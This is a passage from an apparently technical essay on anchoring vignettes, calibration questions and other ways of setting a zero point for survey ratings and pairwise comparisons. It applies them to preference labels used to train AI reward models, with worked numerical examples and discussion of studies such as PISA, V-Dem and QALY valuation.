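Formal tests were less favorable. Van Soest and colleagues rejected a model that assumed response consistency and also assumed that the self-ratings and drink counts measure exactly the same thing. Dropping either assumption improved the fit. The best model, by a criterion that balances fit against complexity, kept response consistency and dropped the other assumption. This seems reasonable, because the number of drinks on a typical drinking day leaves out how often someone drinks.

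### What an objective benchmark can show

Corrected ratings may disagree with a benchmark because people judge themselves and the vignettes by different standards, or because they understand the vignettes differently from one another. The benchmark may also miss part of what the question asks about. This was less of a concern in the drinking study, where the vignettes and the benchmark both counted drinks on one occasion, but everyday trouble with memory covers much more than nine tests can measure.

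The cognitive tests implied a larger correction for age than the vignettes did, possibly because the tests understate the difference in cognition between older and younger people. Suppose older people's cognition is really 1 unit lower, but the tests register a difference of only 0.7. The missing 0.3 will look like stricter self-assessment among older people, so a correction based on the tests will be too large.

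The objective measures and the vignettes gave conflicting results on sex and mobility. Men had fewer mobility problems than women, and according to the objective measures they also understated how well they could move. The vignettes implied that men slightly overstated it. Incomplete measures cannot explain this conflict, because if they missed part of men's real advantage, men were understating their mobility by even more, and the gap between the two results would be larger.

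Both benchmarks involved self-report, since students counted their own drinks and older people reported their own trouble with stairs. But respondents' thresholds affect answers to narrow factual questions less than answers to "how much difficulty" questions. The larger limitation is that good benchmarks exist mainly where researchers need vignettes least. Success with drinking doesn't show that vignettes would work for political influence or any other quality that nobody can measure independently.

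### Whether everyone sees the same vignette

Vignette equivalence is harder to test because nobody can observe the level a respondent perceives. Researchers often check whether respondents put the vignettes in the intended order. In the English study, about 94 percent did so for each topic, counting ties as correct. Bago d'Uva and colleagues then used a more sensitive test of whether the perceived distance between two vignettes varies with characteristics such as age or education, which it should not if everyone perceives the same levels. They rejected equivalence for both cognition (p < 0.001) and mobility (p = 0.001).

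Consider three people who perceive the same three vignettes differently.

| Respondent | Vignette 1 | Vignette 2 | Vignette 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 3 | 5 | 7 |

All three respondents rank the vignettes in the same order. The distance test can detect a group of people like the second respondent, but not a group like the third, who sees every vignette one unit higher. Adding a constant to all the vignettes leaves the differences between them unchanged, just as a prompt offset does. A researcher would wrongly attribute the undetected group's higher ratings to lower thresholds.

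Equivalence may hold within a population but fail between populations. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions on people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries, using objective measures of mobility and cognition. Both assumptions failed between countries. Within countries, equivalence held in India and the African countries except Tanzania, but not in the other Asian countries.

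Misordering can also point to faults in particular vignettes. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* (Weiss and Roberts, 2018) reports that people misordered the World Health Organization's self-care vignettes about 36 percent of the time, versus an average of 10 percent for its other vignettes. It cites Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues (2015), who attribute some systematic misordering to isolated bad vignettes. According to *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, a Swedish study that adapted vignettes about general health, Grol-Prokopczyk has also argued that such vignettes are less likely to violate either assumption than vignettes about a specific disease.

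Bago d'Uva and colleagues suspect that vague wording caused some of the failures in England. One vignette says that Sue "often makes mistakes" with recipes, and readers can differ as much over what "often" means as over "mild" or "severe". They recommend stating exactly what a person can do and how frequently problems arise. But more detail may weaken response consistency. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, which followed patients over time, points out that a detailed character may differ so much from respondents that they feel little empathy and use the scale differently for the character than for themselves. Partly because the assumptions often fail, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) tried replacing the text with pictures in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*.

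### Students' ratings of teachers in 64 cultures

The largest of these studies, *Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports* (He, Buchholz and Klieme, 2017), analyzed answers from 296,415 students in 64 cultures, collected in the 2012 round of PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. Students rated three fictional teachers on support and three on classroom management, then answered four questions on each topic about their own teacher, so in both cases they were judging someone other than themselves.

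Only 63 percent of students rated the support vignettes without a tie or a reversal, and 72 percent did so for classroom management. The share of students who reversed support vignettes was 11 percent in Russia and 63 percent in Albania. Students who misordered these vignettes averaged 454 points in mathematics, compared with 481 for other students. These errors therefore don't average out in comparisons between countries or between stronger and weaker students.

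The correction did make the answers more comparable by one statistical standard. Researchers comparing countries' averages look for *scalar invariance*, meaning that students who perceive the same level of support are expected to give the same answers wherever they live. After He and colleagues recoded the answers against the vignettes, the support scale met this standard when they treated the answers as ordered categories. The management scale met it only marginally, in one of four versions. Neither scale met it when they treated the answers as continuous numbers.

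He and colleagues then corrected each scale with the other scale's vignettes, and both scales again reached scalar invariance. Students' scores corrected with a scale's own vignettes correlated at only 0.44 to 0.48 with their scores corrected with the other scale's. Scalar invariance therefore doesn't show that the vignettes measured the same thing as the scale, and two corrections that both achieve it can rank students quite differently.

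The ranking of countries changed too. Albania, Kazakhstan and Jordan scored highest on teacher support before the correction, and Shanghai, Hong Kong and Macao were at or near the top after it. According to He and colleagues, the new ranking corrects for modest answers in Asian cultures. That is plausible, but the study had no independent measure of teacher support to test it against.

Adjusting for the vignettes improved the prediction of mathematics scores. The association with teacher support went from −0.02 to 0.10, and the association with classroom management also became more positive. Mathematics scores come from a test, so thresholds can't affect them. But part of the increase may come from how the researchers scored students who put the vignettes in the wrong order. When several codes were possible, they used the highest, which appears to have meant the least support, because answers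 ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". These students tended to be weaker at mathematics, so giving them low support scores would by itself create a positive association.

### Personality in Rwanda and the Philippines

Weiss and Roberts applied vignettes to a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, with 423 participants in Rwanda and 143 in the Philippines. Each trait had three vignettes. Those for conscientiousness describe Sophia as careless and lazy, Jacob as efficient but easily distracted, and Emma as always finishing what she starts. The researchers recoded each answer against the three vignettes for its trait.

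Reliability, the consistency of the answers to different questions about the same trait, rose for every trait in both countries. For agreeableness in Rwanda, it went from 0.32 to 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The answers also fitted the expected five-trait structure better, although the fit in the Philippines was still poor.

However, using one set of vignettes to correct several answers can itself make those answers agree. Suppose a participant's answers to two questions, y_1 and y_2, and their vignette rating z are unrelated random numbers, each with variance 1. The correlation between y_1 and y_2 is zero. Now subtract z from both. The corrected answers y_1 − z and y_2 − z each have variance 2, and they share the variance of z, which is 1. Their correlation is therefore 1/2. Nine answers corrected this way would have a reliability of

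(9 × 0.5) / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 0.90,

although they contain no information about personality. Recoding against vignettes is not exactly subtraction, but it has a similar effect, because anyone who happens to rate the vignettes low gets higher codes on every question.

A successful correction might even reduce reliability. Suppose each answer is y_j = q_j + s, where q_j reflects the trait and any error, and s is the shift from the person's thresholds. The vignette rating is z = s + e, where e is error. Subtracting z leaves q_j − e. The correction removes the shared variation in s and adds shared variation in e. If q_j, s and e are unrelated, the answers become more strongly correlated only when e varies more than s, that is, when the vignettes add more noise than they remove. (This assumes that all the questions point the same way. If some ask about diligence and others about laziness, a habit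 of agreeing lowers reliability, and removing it could legitimately raise reliability.)

Correlations with outside outcomes are a better test, and most of them did not improve. Weiss and Roberts expected the corrected scores to more strongly predict life satisfaction and counterproductive behavior, such as embarrassing someone in public. The correlations with life satisfaction mostly stayed about the same. In the Philippines, the correlation with counterproductive behavior weakened from −0.51 to −0.30 for conscientiousness and from −0.50 to −0.19 for agreeableness. If the higher reliability had come from measuring the same traits with less error, these correlations should have strengthened to about −0.55 and −0.59.

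Weiss and Roberts suggest that the correlations fell because they corrected only the personality answers. Participants also reported their own behavior, so shared habits of answering may have inflated the original correlations. Noise from the vignettes would also weaken the correlations. The two explanations are hard to separate without a measure of behavior that doesn't depend on self-report.

### Asking the vignettes first

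PISA and the personality study presented the vignettes before the questions they were used to correct, while the English health survey asked for self-ratings first, as King and colleagues originally recommended. Hopkins and King compared the two orders in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*. According to Bago d'Uva and colleagues' summary, asking the vignettes first made the corrected answers significantly more likely to show the expected relationships between people's backgrounds and their political efficacy or economic class.

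This may be because the vignettes give respondents a common scale, which would help response consistency. But agreement with researchers' expectations is weaker evidence than agreement with an eye chart. The new order also didn't prevent widespread misordering in PISA.

### Calibration questions

The vignette methods so far use a few descriptions for each topic. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, instead ask many *calibration questions*, which should have the same answer for everyone. They use these to estimate each person's general shift a_i and stretch b_i. A simple version adds random error to the straight-line model used earlier with two vignettes:

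r_iq = a_i + b_i · w_q + error,

where r_iq is person i's rating of item q and w_q is the item's common level. The average rating from all respondents can stand in for w_q.

Suppose five items have average ratings of 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80 on a 100-point scale, and Nina rates them 35, 45, 50, 55 and 65. Her ratings follow the line 25 + 0.5w, where w is the average rating, so she uses half the usual range. If she rates her own life satisfaction at 60, the corrected value is (60 − 25)/0.5 = 70.

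Real ratings would not fall exactly on a line. If each of Nina's ratings had a random error of 10 points, the estimate of her stretch from five items would have a standard error of about 0.22. An estimate one standard error too low, 0.28 instead of 0.5, would raise her corrected rating from 70 to about 86. Twenty items with the same spread would halve the standard error, which is the main reason to use many items.

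Benjamin and colleagues found that about 3,350 online workers differed substantially in how they used scales, and that these differences were related to demographics. Correcting for them changed some results about well-being but not others. The approach works best if people's habits of using scales carry over from one topic to another. The PISA results are a reason for caution, because vignettes about classroom management were a poor substitute for vignettes about teacher support.

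### Experts who rate countries

The survey project most similar to annotation is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), which asks experts to rate political institutions around the world, such as how often a country's highest court simply follows the government's wishes. Most experts rate one country over many years, so an expert on Peru and an expert on Nepal may have no case in common. Preference labels within prompts raise the same problem.

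V-Dem connects the ratings of experts on different countries in two ways. Some experts rate several countries, and experts on different countries also rate the same vignettes about fictional ones. Suppose the expert on Peru and the expert on Nepal both give their country's court a 3 for independence, but the expert on Peru gives a vignette a 3 and the expert on Nepal gives the same vignette a 1. If both understand the vignette the same way, the expert on Nepal is stricter, and Nepal's court is probably more independent than Peru's.

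The project combines all these ratings in an item-response model, a statistical model that estimates the quality of the cases and the habits of the raters together. If z is the actual level of a case, the chance that expert r gives it category k or lower is

Φ(τ_(r,k) − β_r · z).

Each expert has their own thresholds τ_(r,k) and discrimination β_r, so the model can distinguish a strict expert from an unreliable one. Ratings from experts with low discrimination count for less. The model treats a vignette as another case, with the same z for everyone who rates it.

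Few experts rate enough shared cases to determine all their thresholds. The model therefore assumes that an expert's thresholds are probably close to the average for experts on the same country, and that these country averages are close to a worldwide average. When few ratings connect two countries, the comparison between them depends heavily on this assumption, just as a prior determines the offset between two unconnected prompts.

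V-Dem's experts rate countries, not themselves, so they face nothing like the pressure to justify being out of work. This makes response consistency more plausible, but not certain. An expert who has studied a real country for years knows the fictional one only from a short description, and may judge the familiar case by a different standard.

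## Earlier methods for giving comparison data a zero point

Vignettes correct ratings, so researchers who collect comparisons have had to find a zero point in other ways. They were working on this problem long before anyone trained a reward model. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the choices unchanged, so each of their methods requires respondents to do more than say which single item is better.

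### One gift or two

In *The Measurement of Value*, a 1952 talk, Thurstone described an experiment on birthday presents. Several hundred people chose between single gifts, which put the gifts on a scale without a zero. They also chose between two gifts together and a third gift alone. Thurstone and Lyle Jones published the method in 1957.

The method assumes that values add. If u is a gift's value measured from the real zero, then u(AB) = u(A) + u(B). The comparisons supply only scores s, which differ from the real values by an unknown constant K, so that u = s + K for single gifts and bundles alike. Substituting gives

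s(AB) + K = s(A) + K + s(B) + K,

and therefore

K = s(AB) − s(A) − s(B).

K doesn't cancel because it appears once on the left and twice on the right.

Suppose people choose B over A 73 percent of the time, C over B 82 percent of the time, and the bundle AB over C 62 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these gaps are 1, 1.5 and 0.5. With A set to 0, B is at 1, C at 2.5 and the bundle at 3. K is then 3 − 0 − 1 = 2, and adding K to each score gives the real values: 2 for A, 3 for B, 4.5 for C and 5 for the bundle. A gift worth zero adds nothing to a bundle, and one with a negative value makes it worse.

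If a bundle's value differs from the sum of its gifts' values, the zero point is off by the difference. If A and B are two similar novels, the pair may be worth 4 instead of 5. K then comes out as 1, and every gift appears to be worth one unit less than it is. Thurstone expected diminishing returns to be barely noticeable among four or five different gifts. Several bundles provide a partial check, because each gives its own estimate of K. But if every bundle falls short by the same amount, the estimates will all have the same wrong value.

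Wainer, Fairbank and Hough (1978), in *Predicting the Impact of Simple and Compound Life Change Events*, applied the method to five events, ranging from a change in responsibilities at work to a spouse's infidelity. Students judged which event, or pair of events, would have the greater impact. The researchers estimated K from nine of the ten pairs. They left out the combination of new responsibilities at work and starting a business, because starting a business seemed to change what the new responsibilities meant.

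The researchers had set the mildest event to 0, so K is the estimated impact of that event. K was 1.24 for 33 White American students and 0.45 for 41 Mexican American students. The groups differ less relative to the range of their scores: K was roughly 30 percent of the first group's range (about 4 units) and 25 percent of the second's (1.8 units).

With these values of K, the sum of two events' impacts typically differed from the impact of the pair by 0.24 units in the first group and 0.12 in the second. Wainer and colleagues also report correlations of 0.95 and 0.93 between the predicted and actual impacts of the pairs. These correlations support adding the impacts, but they would be the same for any K, so they are not evidence for where the zero lies.

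In *A Rational Origin Obtained by the Method of Contingent Paired Comparisons*, Shuford, Jones and Bock (1960) had people choose between lotteries to locate the zero for four of the birthday gifts, measuring each gift's value relative to receiving nothing. In the example above, someone who values A at 2 and B at 3 should be indifferent between getting A for sure and a two-thirds chance of B, because 2/3 × 3 = 2. If the values were 1 and 2, the chance would be one half. The method assumes that people value a gamble at the probability of winning times the value of the prize.

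The lotteries and the bundles gave the same zero and the same unit. The two methods rely on different assumptions, one about gambles and one about bundles, so their agreement is good evidence for both assumptions, at least for a few gifts.

Bundles would be harder to use with AI responses. A second correct answer to the same question is worth little once someone has the first, so the value of the pair isn't the sum of the two answers' values. The values of answers to different prompts might add up, but annotators would then have to compare a bundle such as a recipe and a contract with a third response.

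### Adding ratings to comparisons

Ulf Böckenholt's *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004) presents three methods for dealing with the missing zero point. The most direct approach is to collect some judgments of absolute level, such as ratings, and analyze them together with the comparisons.

Let r_a be an item's score from the comparisons and c the missing constant. If zero is the threshold for calling something "good", the ratings add the equation

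P(a rated "good" or better) = σ(r_a + c).

Suppose annotators prefer response C to response D 73 percent of the time, which puts C one unit above D. If 62 percent of all the annotators rate C "good" or better, C is 0.5 units above the threshold for "good" and D is 0.5 units below it. The model then predicts that 38 percent will rate D "good" or better, so if 80 percent do, something is wrong with the model.

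The approach assumes that ratings and choices reflect the same underlying values. Thurstone described a study of food preferences that supports this assumption. Several hundred men rated 40 foods on a nine-step scale of like and dislike, and said what they would choose from 16 menus. Thurstone used the ratings to predict the share of men who would choose each dish. The 56 predictions were within 4 percentage points of the actual shares, except for a choice between roast beef and fried chicken, where the error was 8 points. But choices from a menu depend only on differences between dishes, so the accurate predictions don't show that the ratings had the right level.

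The level is the weak point because it also requires everyone to have the same threshold for "good", or at least the groups being compared to have the same average threshold. Orme (2009), in *Using Calibration Questions to Obtain Absolute Scaling in MaxDiff*, designed a severe test of this assumption for Sawtooth Software, a survey software company. In MaxDiff, also called best-worst scaling, people see a few items at a time and choose the best and the worst. Like pairwise comparison, it has no zero point.

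Shortly before the 2008 US presidential election, 150 people who leaned Democratic judged 30 political goals in this way. Orme split the goals into the 15 with the highest scores and the 15 with the lowest, and gave each half to new respondents. No comparison connected the two halves, just as none connects responses to two different prompts. The new respondents also rated five of their goals from "extremely bad" to "extremely good", and Orme used the boundary between "good" and "very good" as the common zero.

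People who saw the 15 best goals gave their favorite an average of 3.98 out of 5, while those who saw the 15 worst gave theirs 3.99. They had apparently adjusted their standards to the goals in front of them, so the ratings of the favorites contained almost no information about which list was better. Ratings of the goals that people eliminated first did differ, at 3.16 and 2.30 respectively. An annotator who rates only the responses of a strong AI model might become stricter in the same way.

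Orme then checked how well each correction recovered the original scores for all 30 goals, using R², the share of variation in one set of scores that another set accounts for. The ratings gave an R² of 0.70, compared with 0.96 between the scores from random halves of the original respondents. The ratings' R² rose to 0.83 when people first named the best and worst goals they could think of and rated those too.

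The best result, 0.91, came from replacing the ratings with comparisons between the goals people had named and the goals on their list. Of those who saw the weaker list, 70 percent preferred their own best goal to the list's winner, compared with 25 percent of those who saw the stronger list. A second study, on consumer confidence in Canada, gave an R² of 0.85.

Even this method assumes that one person's best and worst ideas are about as good and as bad as another's. Lynd Bacon, who commented on the work, compared it to asking people in Seattle and in Waco, Texas, to find the tallest and shortest trees around them, which won't be the same heights in both places.

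### Asking whether items pass a bar

Jordan Louviere, who invented best-worst scaling, suggested a simpler question. After choosing the best and worst of four items, respondents say whether all, some, or none of the four are important. The researcher treats the threshold for "important" as another item and fixes its score at zero. An answer of "all" means that every item exceeded the threshold, which item a does with probability σ(r_a − 0). An item is considered important if its score is positive.

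Orme (2009), in *Anchored Scaling in MaxDiff Using Dual Response*, tried the question on 24 features of fast-food drive-throughs. As before, new groups saw only the better or the worse half. Respondents who saw the better features said all four were important 44 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for those who saw the worse features. The resulting scores recovered the original ones with an R² of 0.95 in one version of the survey and 0.94 in another. The extra question took about three seconds to answer.

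These are averages over groups of 54 to 60 people recruited in the same way, so strict and lenient respondents largely balanced out. Orme calls the scores "anchored" rather than "absolute" because people may set different thresholds, and culture may affect how readily they call something important. The extra question reintroduces this kind of bias, which best-worst choices avoid.

*Threshold Determination Using Extensions of Best-Worst Scaling* (Beisecker, Schlereth and Eggers, 2021) shows that the average item is a poor substitute for the bar. In one study, 496 people compared nine organizations they might donate to and said whether they were "rather likely" or "rather unlikely" to donate. In a version with the all, some or none question, the animal-rights group PETA had an average score of 0.52, well above the middle of the nine, but was 0.77 below the bar. In a second study, 306 people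 compared nine ways to protect the environment. Eating less meat had the lowest score, −1.09, but was 0.58 above the bar. A developer who treats an average response as acceptable could similarly accept responses that are below the bar or reject responses that are above it.

Beisecker and colleagues also varied the question. One version asked how many of the three items shown were acceptable, and another asked only about the middle item, the one the respondent had not picked as best or worst. The donation study added a version that asked about each organization separately at the end. For the average respondent, the same items came out as acceptable in every version. But the format can matter a great deal in ordinary choice experiments. The paper cites studies in which people chose "none of these" twice as often when it was offered in a separate question after a forced choice.

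Individual answers were less stable. People classified 82 percent of the organizations consistently when asked for a count, and 92 percent when asked about the middle item. Part of the difference is probably due to people having fewer chances to contradict themselves when they make fewer judgments.

### Full health and death

Health economists need a zero that means the same thing for every disease. They measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which multiply length of life by its quality. Quality is 1 for full health, 0 for death, and negative for states people consider worse than death. Choices between pairs of health states can't be used on their own to determine where 0 and 1 lie.

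One solution is to include death among the options, so that respondents sometimes choose between an illness and dying immediately. If s is a score from all these choices, the value of health state h is

u(h) = (s(h) − s(dead)) / (s(full health) − s(dead)).

The same formula placed Lena and Omar between Moses and Alison, but here the anchors are death and full health. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt note in *Modeling Subjective Health Outcomes* that researchers can also build the two anchor values directly into a Thurstone model.

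Suppose the scores are 0 for full health, −1 for mild asthma, −3 for severe asthma and −4 for death. Mild asthma then has a value of 0.75 and severe asthma 0.25. If the score for death were −2, the values would be 0.5 and −0.5, even though the choices between mild and severe asthma would be the same.

The method assumes that people weigh death against an illness in the same way as they weigh two illnesses against each other. It also requires respondents to sometimes choose death over an illness. *A Comparison of Methods for Converting DCE Values* (Rowen, Brazier and Van Hout, 2014) reports that 66 percent of respondents in one valuation study regarded no health state as worse than death. If a respondent never chooses death, the score for death could be arbitrarily low, as with any item that loses every comparison.

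The time trade-off is a different question, which usually doesn't require respondents to choose between an illness and immediate death. They say how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given state. An answer of seven years gives the state a value of 0.7, assuming that each year counts equally. The researcher can then rescale the scores from the choices so that the worst state has its time trade-off value. If severe asthma were the worst state and had a value of 0.4, the three units between it and full health would count for 0.6 in total, or 0.2 each, and mild asthma would have a value of 0.8 instead of 0.75.

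Rowen and colleagues compared these two methods with two newer ones that make more use of the time trade-off. One fits a curve from the choice scores to the time trade-off values, and the other fits a single model to both kinds of data. They used choices between asthma states from 263 people and time trade-offs from 307. When anchored to death or to the worst state, predictions differed from the average time trade-off values by 0.075 to 0.093 on average, depending on the model. With the two newer methods, the difference was 0.052 to 0.084. Over ten years, an error of 0.08 amounts to 0.8 QALYs, the equivalent of 0.8 years in full health.

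The comparison favors the newer methods because the researchers judged every method by how well it predicted time trade-off values. Rowen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard. The errors measure how far each method was from the time trade-off values, so they don't show which method came closest to what people really value.

The position of a fixed anchor relative to the other items can depend on the question asked. Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2020), in *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors*, had people value health states both for an adult and for a ten-year-old child. The anchoring methods gave broadly similar results. But when respondents located death directly among the health states, the worst state had a higher value for the child than for the adult, though it was below death for both. Sampson, Parkin and Devlin (2020), in *Drop Dead*, ask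 whether theory requires death as an anchor.

### Specimens of known quality

A rating scale can also define its categories with examples. Thurstone, who used handwriting to explain comparative judgment, mentions scales that mark their intervals with specimens instead of descriptive phrases. Teachers can assess pupils' writing in the same way. They first compare many scripts in pairs to place them on a common scale, then keep a few well-spaced ones as calibrated exemplars. A marker then places each new script among these exemplars.

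If the exemplars have scores of 1, 2 and 3, and a new script is better than the second but worse than the third, its score r satisfies

2 < r < 3.

Like vignettes, the exemplars connect scripts that nobody has compared directly, if markers agree about the exemplars' quality. Markers must also be able to compare different kinds of writing, and they may find it hard to place a short story among exemplars that are all persuasive essays. Someone also has to decide which exemplar is just good enough to pass.

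### Choosing the anchor

All of these methods need more than comparisons of single items to set a zero, and their zeros mean different things. For birthday presents, zero is receiving nothing, while in Orme's drive-through study it is the least that respondents would call important. An AI answer that saves the user a little work would be above the first kind of zero, because it is better than no answer, but it could easily fall below a bar for "acceptable". A confidently wrong legal answer might be below both.

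A developer deciding whether to show an answer needs to know whether it is better than no answer, while one selecting training examples probably needs a higher bar. The same responses and pairwise labels can therefore have different zero points, depending on the decision the scores are used for.

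## Applying the vignette method to preference labels

Moses and Alison work as anchors because every respondent judges them, and a fixed AI response that every annotator judges could work the same way. *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) points out that data labeling is much like a web survey, since annotators see one item after another and choose from a set of answers. Most parts of the vignette method have a direct counterpart in preference labeling.

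| In the survey | In annotation |
| --- | --- |
| Respondent | Annotator |
| Anchoring vignette | Fixed response that all annotators judge |
| Self-assessment | Judgment of a new response |
| Respondent's level | Quality of the new response |

Vignettes should add proportionally less work in annotation than in surveys. A survey respondent may read five vignettes to correct a single self-assessment. An annotator might judge 500 new responses, so ten fixed responses would add 2 percent to the work. Several annotators can also judge the same new response, as V-Dem's experts do with a country, whereas only the respondent can give a self-assessment.

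However, the survey model can't use pairwise labels directly. CHOPIT models a person's choice of category, and a label recording that Ana preferred A to B contains no category. Developers could solve this problem in two ways. In a *rating design*, annotators rate new and fixed responses as well as choosing between pairs, which restores both the thresholds and the information about level. In a *comparison design*, annotators choose between new responses and fixed ones, so no thresholds are involved.

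### Ratings and labels in one model

In the rating design, the developer fits the labels and the ratings together. Each label contributes the usual factor to the likelihood,

σ(β_i(r_w − r_l)),

where β_i is annotator i's discrimination. Each rating contributes the probability that the response falls between two of that annotator's thresholds. If annotator i puts response a in category k, the factor is

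σ(β_i(τ_(i,k) − r_a)) − σ(β_i(τ_(i,k−1) − r_a)).

Fixed responses enter through the same formula, with scores that are the same for every annotator.

As in CHOPIT, the fixed responses prevent a change in the thresholds from cancelling an offset in the scores. If the developer adds 1 to the scores of all the legal answers, the ratings of those answers become less probable unless the raters' thresholds also rise by 1. But the higher thresholds would fit the same raters' ratings of the fixed responses badly.

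For example, Ana rates a recipe 4 and Ben rates a legal answer 3, so the recipe looks better. Both also rate a fixed response with a quality of 6.5, and Ana gives it a 4 while Ben gives it a 3. Each rater has put the new response in the same category as the fixed one, so the ratings no longer favor the recipe. More fixed responses would locate the thresholds more exactly. If Ben gives a 2 to a response at 4.8 and a 3 to one at 5.2, his threshold between 2 and 3 is between those two qualities, apart from random error.

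Image researchers have already built similar models. *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* (Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues, 2019) combines ratings and pairwise comparisons in one probabilistic model, which also makes it possible to merge existing datasets.

A joint model assumes that people rate and choose by the same criteria, which isn't always true. Ghafouri and colleagues mention preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher rating. When Kovatchev (2025) collected both single ratings and preferences for the same RLHF data, the two sets of labels were correlated but not identical. A cautious developer could fit the preference labels first and use the ratings only to estimate one offset for each prompt. Conflicts between ratings and choices then wouldn't change the order of responses within a prompt.

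### A response between two references

In the comparison design, each prompt has a low reference response with score v_L and a high one with score v_H. Annotators choose between each new response and each reference. If p_L and p_H are the chances that annotator i prefers new response x to the low and high references, the Bradley-Terry model gives

log(p_L / (1 − p_L)) = β_i(r_x − v_L)

log(p_H / (1 − p_H)) = β_i(r_x − v_H).

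Suppose the response beats the low reference 90 percent of the time and the high one 30 percent of the time. The log odds are 2.197 and −0.847. Subtracting the second from the first gives β_i(v_H − v_L) = 3.044, and dividing by this removes the discrimination:

(r_x − v_L) / (v_H − v_L) = 2.197 / 3.044 = 0.72.

The response is 72 percent of the way from the low reference to the high one. The calculation is the same as the formula used to place Omar between Moses and Alison, but with log odds instead of differences between ratings.

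An annotator with half the discrimination makes less decisive choices but puts the response in the same position.

| | Careful annotator | Half the discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers the response to the low reference | 90% | 75% |
| Prefers the response to the high reference | 30% | 39.6% |
| Log odds | 2.197 and −0.847 | 1.099 and −0.424 |
| Position | 0.72 | 0.72 |

With only the low reference, the response would be 2.197 units above it for the careful annotator and 1.099 for the other, because one reference fixes the origin of the scale but leaves the unit dependent on the annotator. Adding the second reference sets the unit to the distance between the two references.

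The Bradley-Terry model also predicts from these numbers that the careful annotator will prefer the high reference to the low one 95.5 percent of the time, and the other annotator 82.1 percent of the time. Developers can check this by asking the annotators to compare the two references. If the careful annotator prefers the high reference only 80 percent of the time, the model doesn't fit these three responses, and the position of 0.72 is unreliable.

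Low discrimination makes the position less precise but doesn't bias it. With 20 labels against each reference, the standard error of the position is about 0.13 for the careful annotator and 0.24 for the other. With 100 labels, it falls to 0.06 and 0.11. No developer would ask one person to repeat a comparison 100 times, so the labels would come from many people, and the developer would estimate each person's discrimination from all of their choices.

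### References for different prompts

All survey respondents read the same vignette about Moses, but in the comparison design a recipe and a legal answer need different references, each written for its own prompt. A recipe and a legal answer both at 0.72 are equally good only if the low references for the two prompts are equally good and the high references are too.

Comparisons within prompts can't test this assumption, because a prompt offset moves the references and the new responses together and leaves their relative positions unchanged. Using references replaces an unknown offset for each prompt with an assumption about each prompt. King and colleagues raised a similar objection to an older survey method, in which experts designate certain questions as anchors that work the same way for everyone, because the method doesn't explain how the experts know this.

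Comparisons between the references provide a partial check on how far apart they are in quality. Suppose the careful annotator prefers the high reference to the low one 95.5 percent of the time for recipes but 80 percent for legal answers. Either the legal references are closer together in quality, or the annotator finds legal answers harder to judge.

The rating design can use the same references for every prompt. An annotator's ratings of ten fixed responses to ten assorted prompts could show how strict the annotator is, and the developer could apply the result to all of that annotator's ratings. This assumes that the annotator is equally strict on every topic, but someone may well demand more of a legal answer than of a recipe. PISA's vignettes transferred poorly from one topic to another.

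As an example of misjudged references, suppose a developer believes that every low reference has a quality of 4 and every high reference a quality of 8. The table shows three responses to a legal prompt whose references are worse than the developer believes.

| Position between the references | Quality the developer calculates | Actual quality if both references are 1 point worse | Actual quality if only the high reference is 1 point worse |
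| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.72 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| 1.20 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 7.6 |

When both references are a point worse than assumed, every response to that prompt appears a point better than it is. If the bar for showing an answer is 6, the middle response passes when it should fail. When only the high reference is wrong, the error grows with the response's position. In general, for a response at position t,

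error = (1 − t) · e_L + t · e_H,

where e_L and e_H are the amounts by which the developer overestimates the two references. Methods that subtract a single reference's score depend on the same assumption, and the whole of that reference's error passes to every response.

More labels make the positions more precise but don't reduce this error. If the errors are independent across prompts and typically about 1 point, the estimated difference between two responses to different prompts will typically be off by about 1.4 points. Averages over many prompts are less affected, unless the errors for a topic mostly go in the same direction, as they would if the developer overrated all the legal references.

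### Finding references of equal quality

A small panel of experts could grade the references for every prompt, with more time and care than annotators can give to each new response. Whether this saves work depends on how many new responses each prompt has. For 10,000 prompts with two references each, the panel would have to grade 20,000 references. If each prompt has only two new responses, the panel could grade those instead with about the same work. If each prompt has 50, grading the references takes much less work than grading all 500,000 responses.

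Experts' grades are still ratings, so they can differ in strictness. If lawyers grade the legal references and cooks grade the recipes, any difference in strictness between them will end up in the prompt offsets. Both groups would therefore need to grade some of the same cases, as V-Dem's experts do.

A developer could instead define the levels in a written rubric. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal tasks, annotators with legal knowledge wrote a rubric for each task from a reference answer, the task's requirements and the relevant law. For tasks without a simple scoring rule, an AI model scored the candidate responses against the rubric. A person then checked each pair of responses, and the researchers kept only the pairs where the person agreed with the scores.

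A low reference might be a response that meets four of ten rubric criteria, and a high one a response that meets eight. But meeting eight criteria can be easy for one prompt and hard for another, depending on what the rubric's author chose to include. *LegalRewardBench* avoids this problem because it uses rubrics to order responses to the same query. Making references equivalent across prompts would require level descriptions that apply to every prompt. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) uses a general truthfulness scale, on which 1 is a clear falsehood and 5 is fully truthful and not misleading. A scale like this is reasonable for factual questions, but it doesn't measure whether a true answer is useful.

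**Comparisons across prompts.** Annotators can also compare the references with one another. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), people compared instruction-response pairs with different instructions. They were generally willing to choose, and sometimes preferred a response that had lost under its own instruction to one that had won under another. We would expect this if the offsets differ, because if two recipes are good and two contracts are bad, even the worse recipe can be better than either contract.

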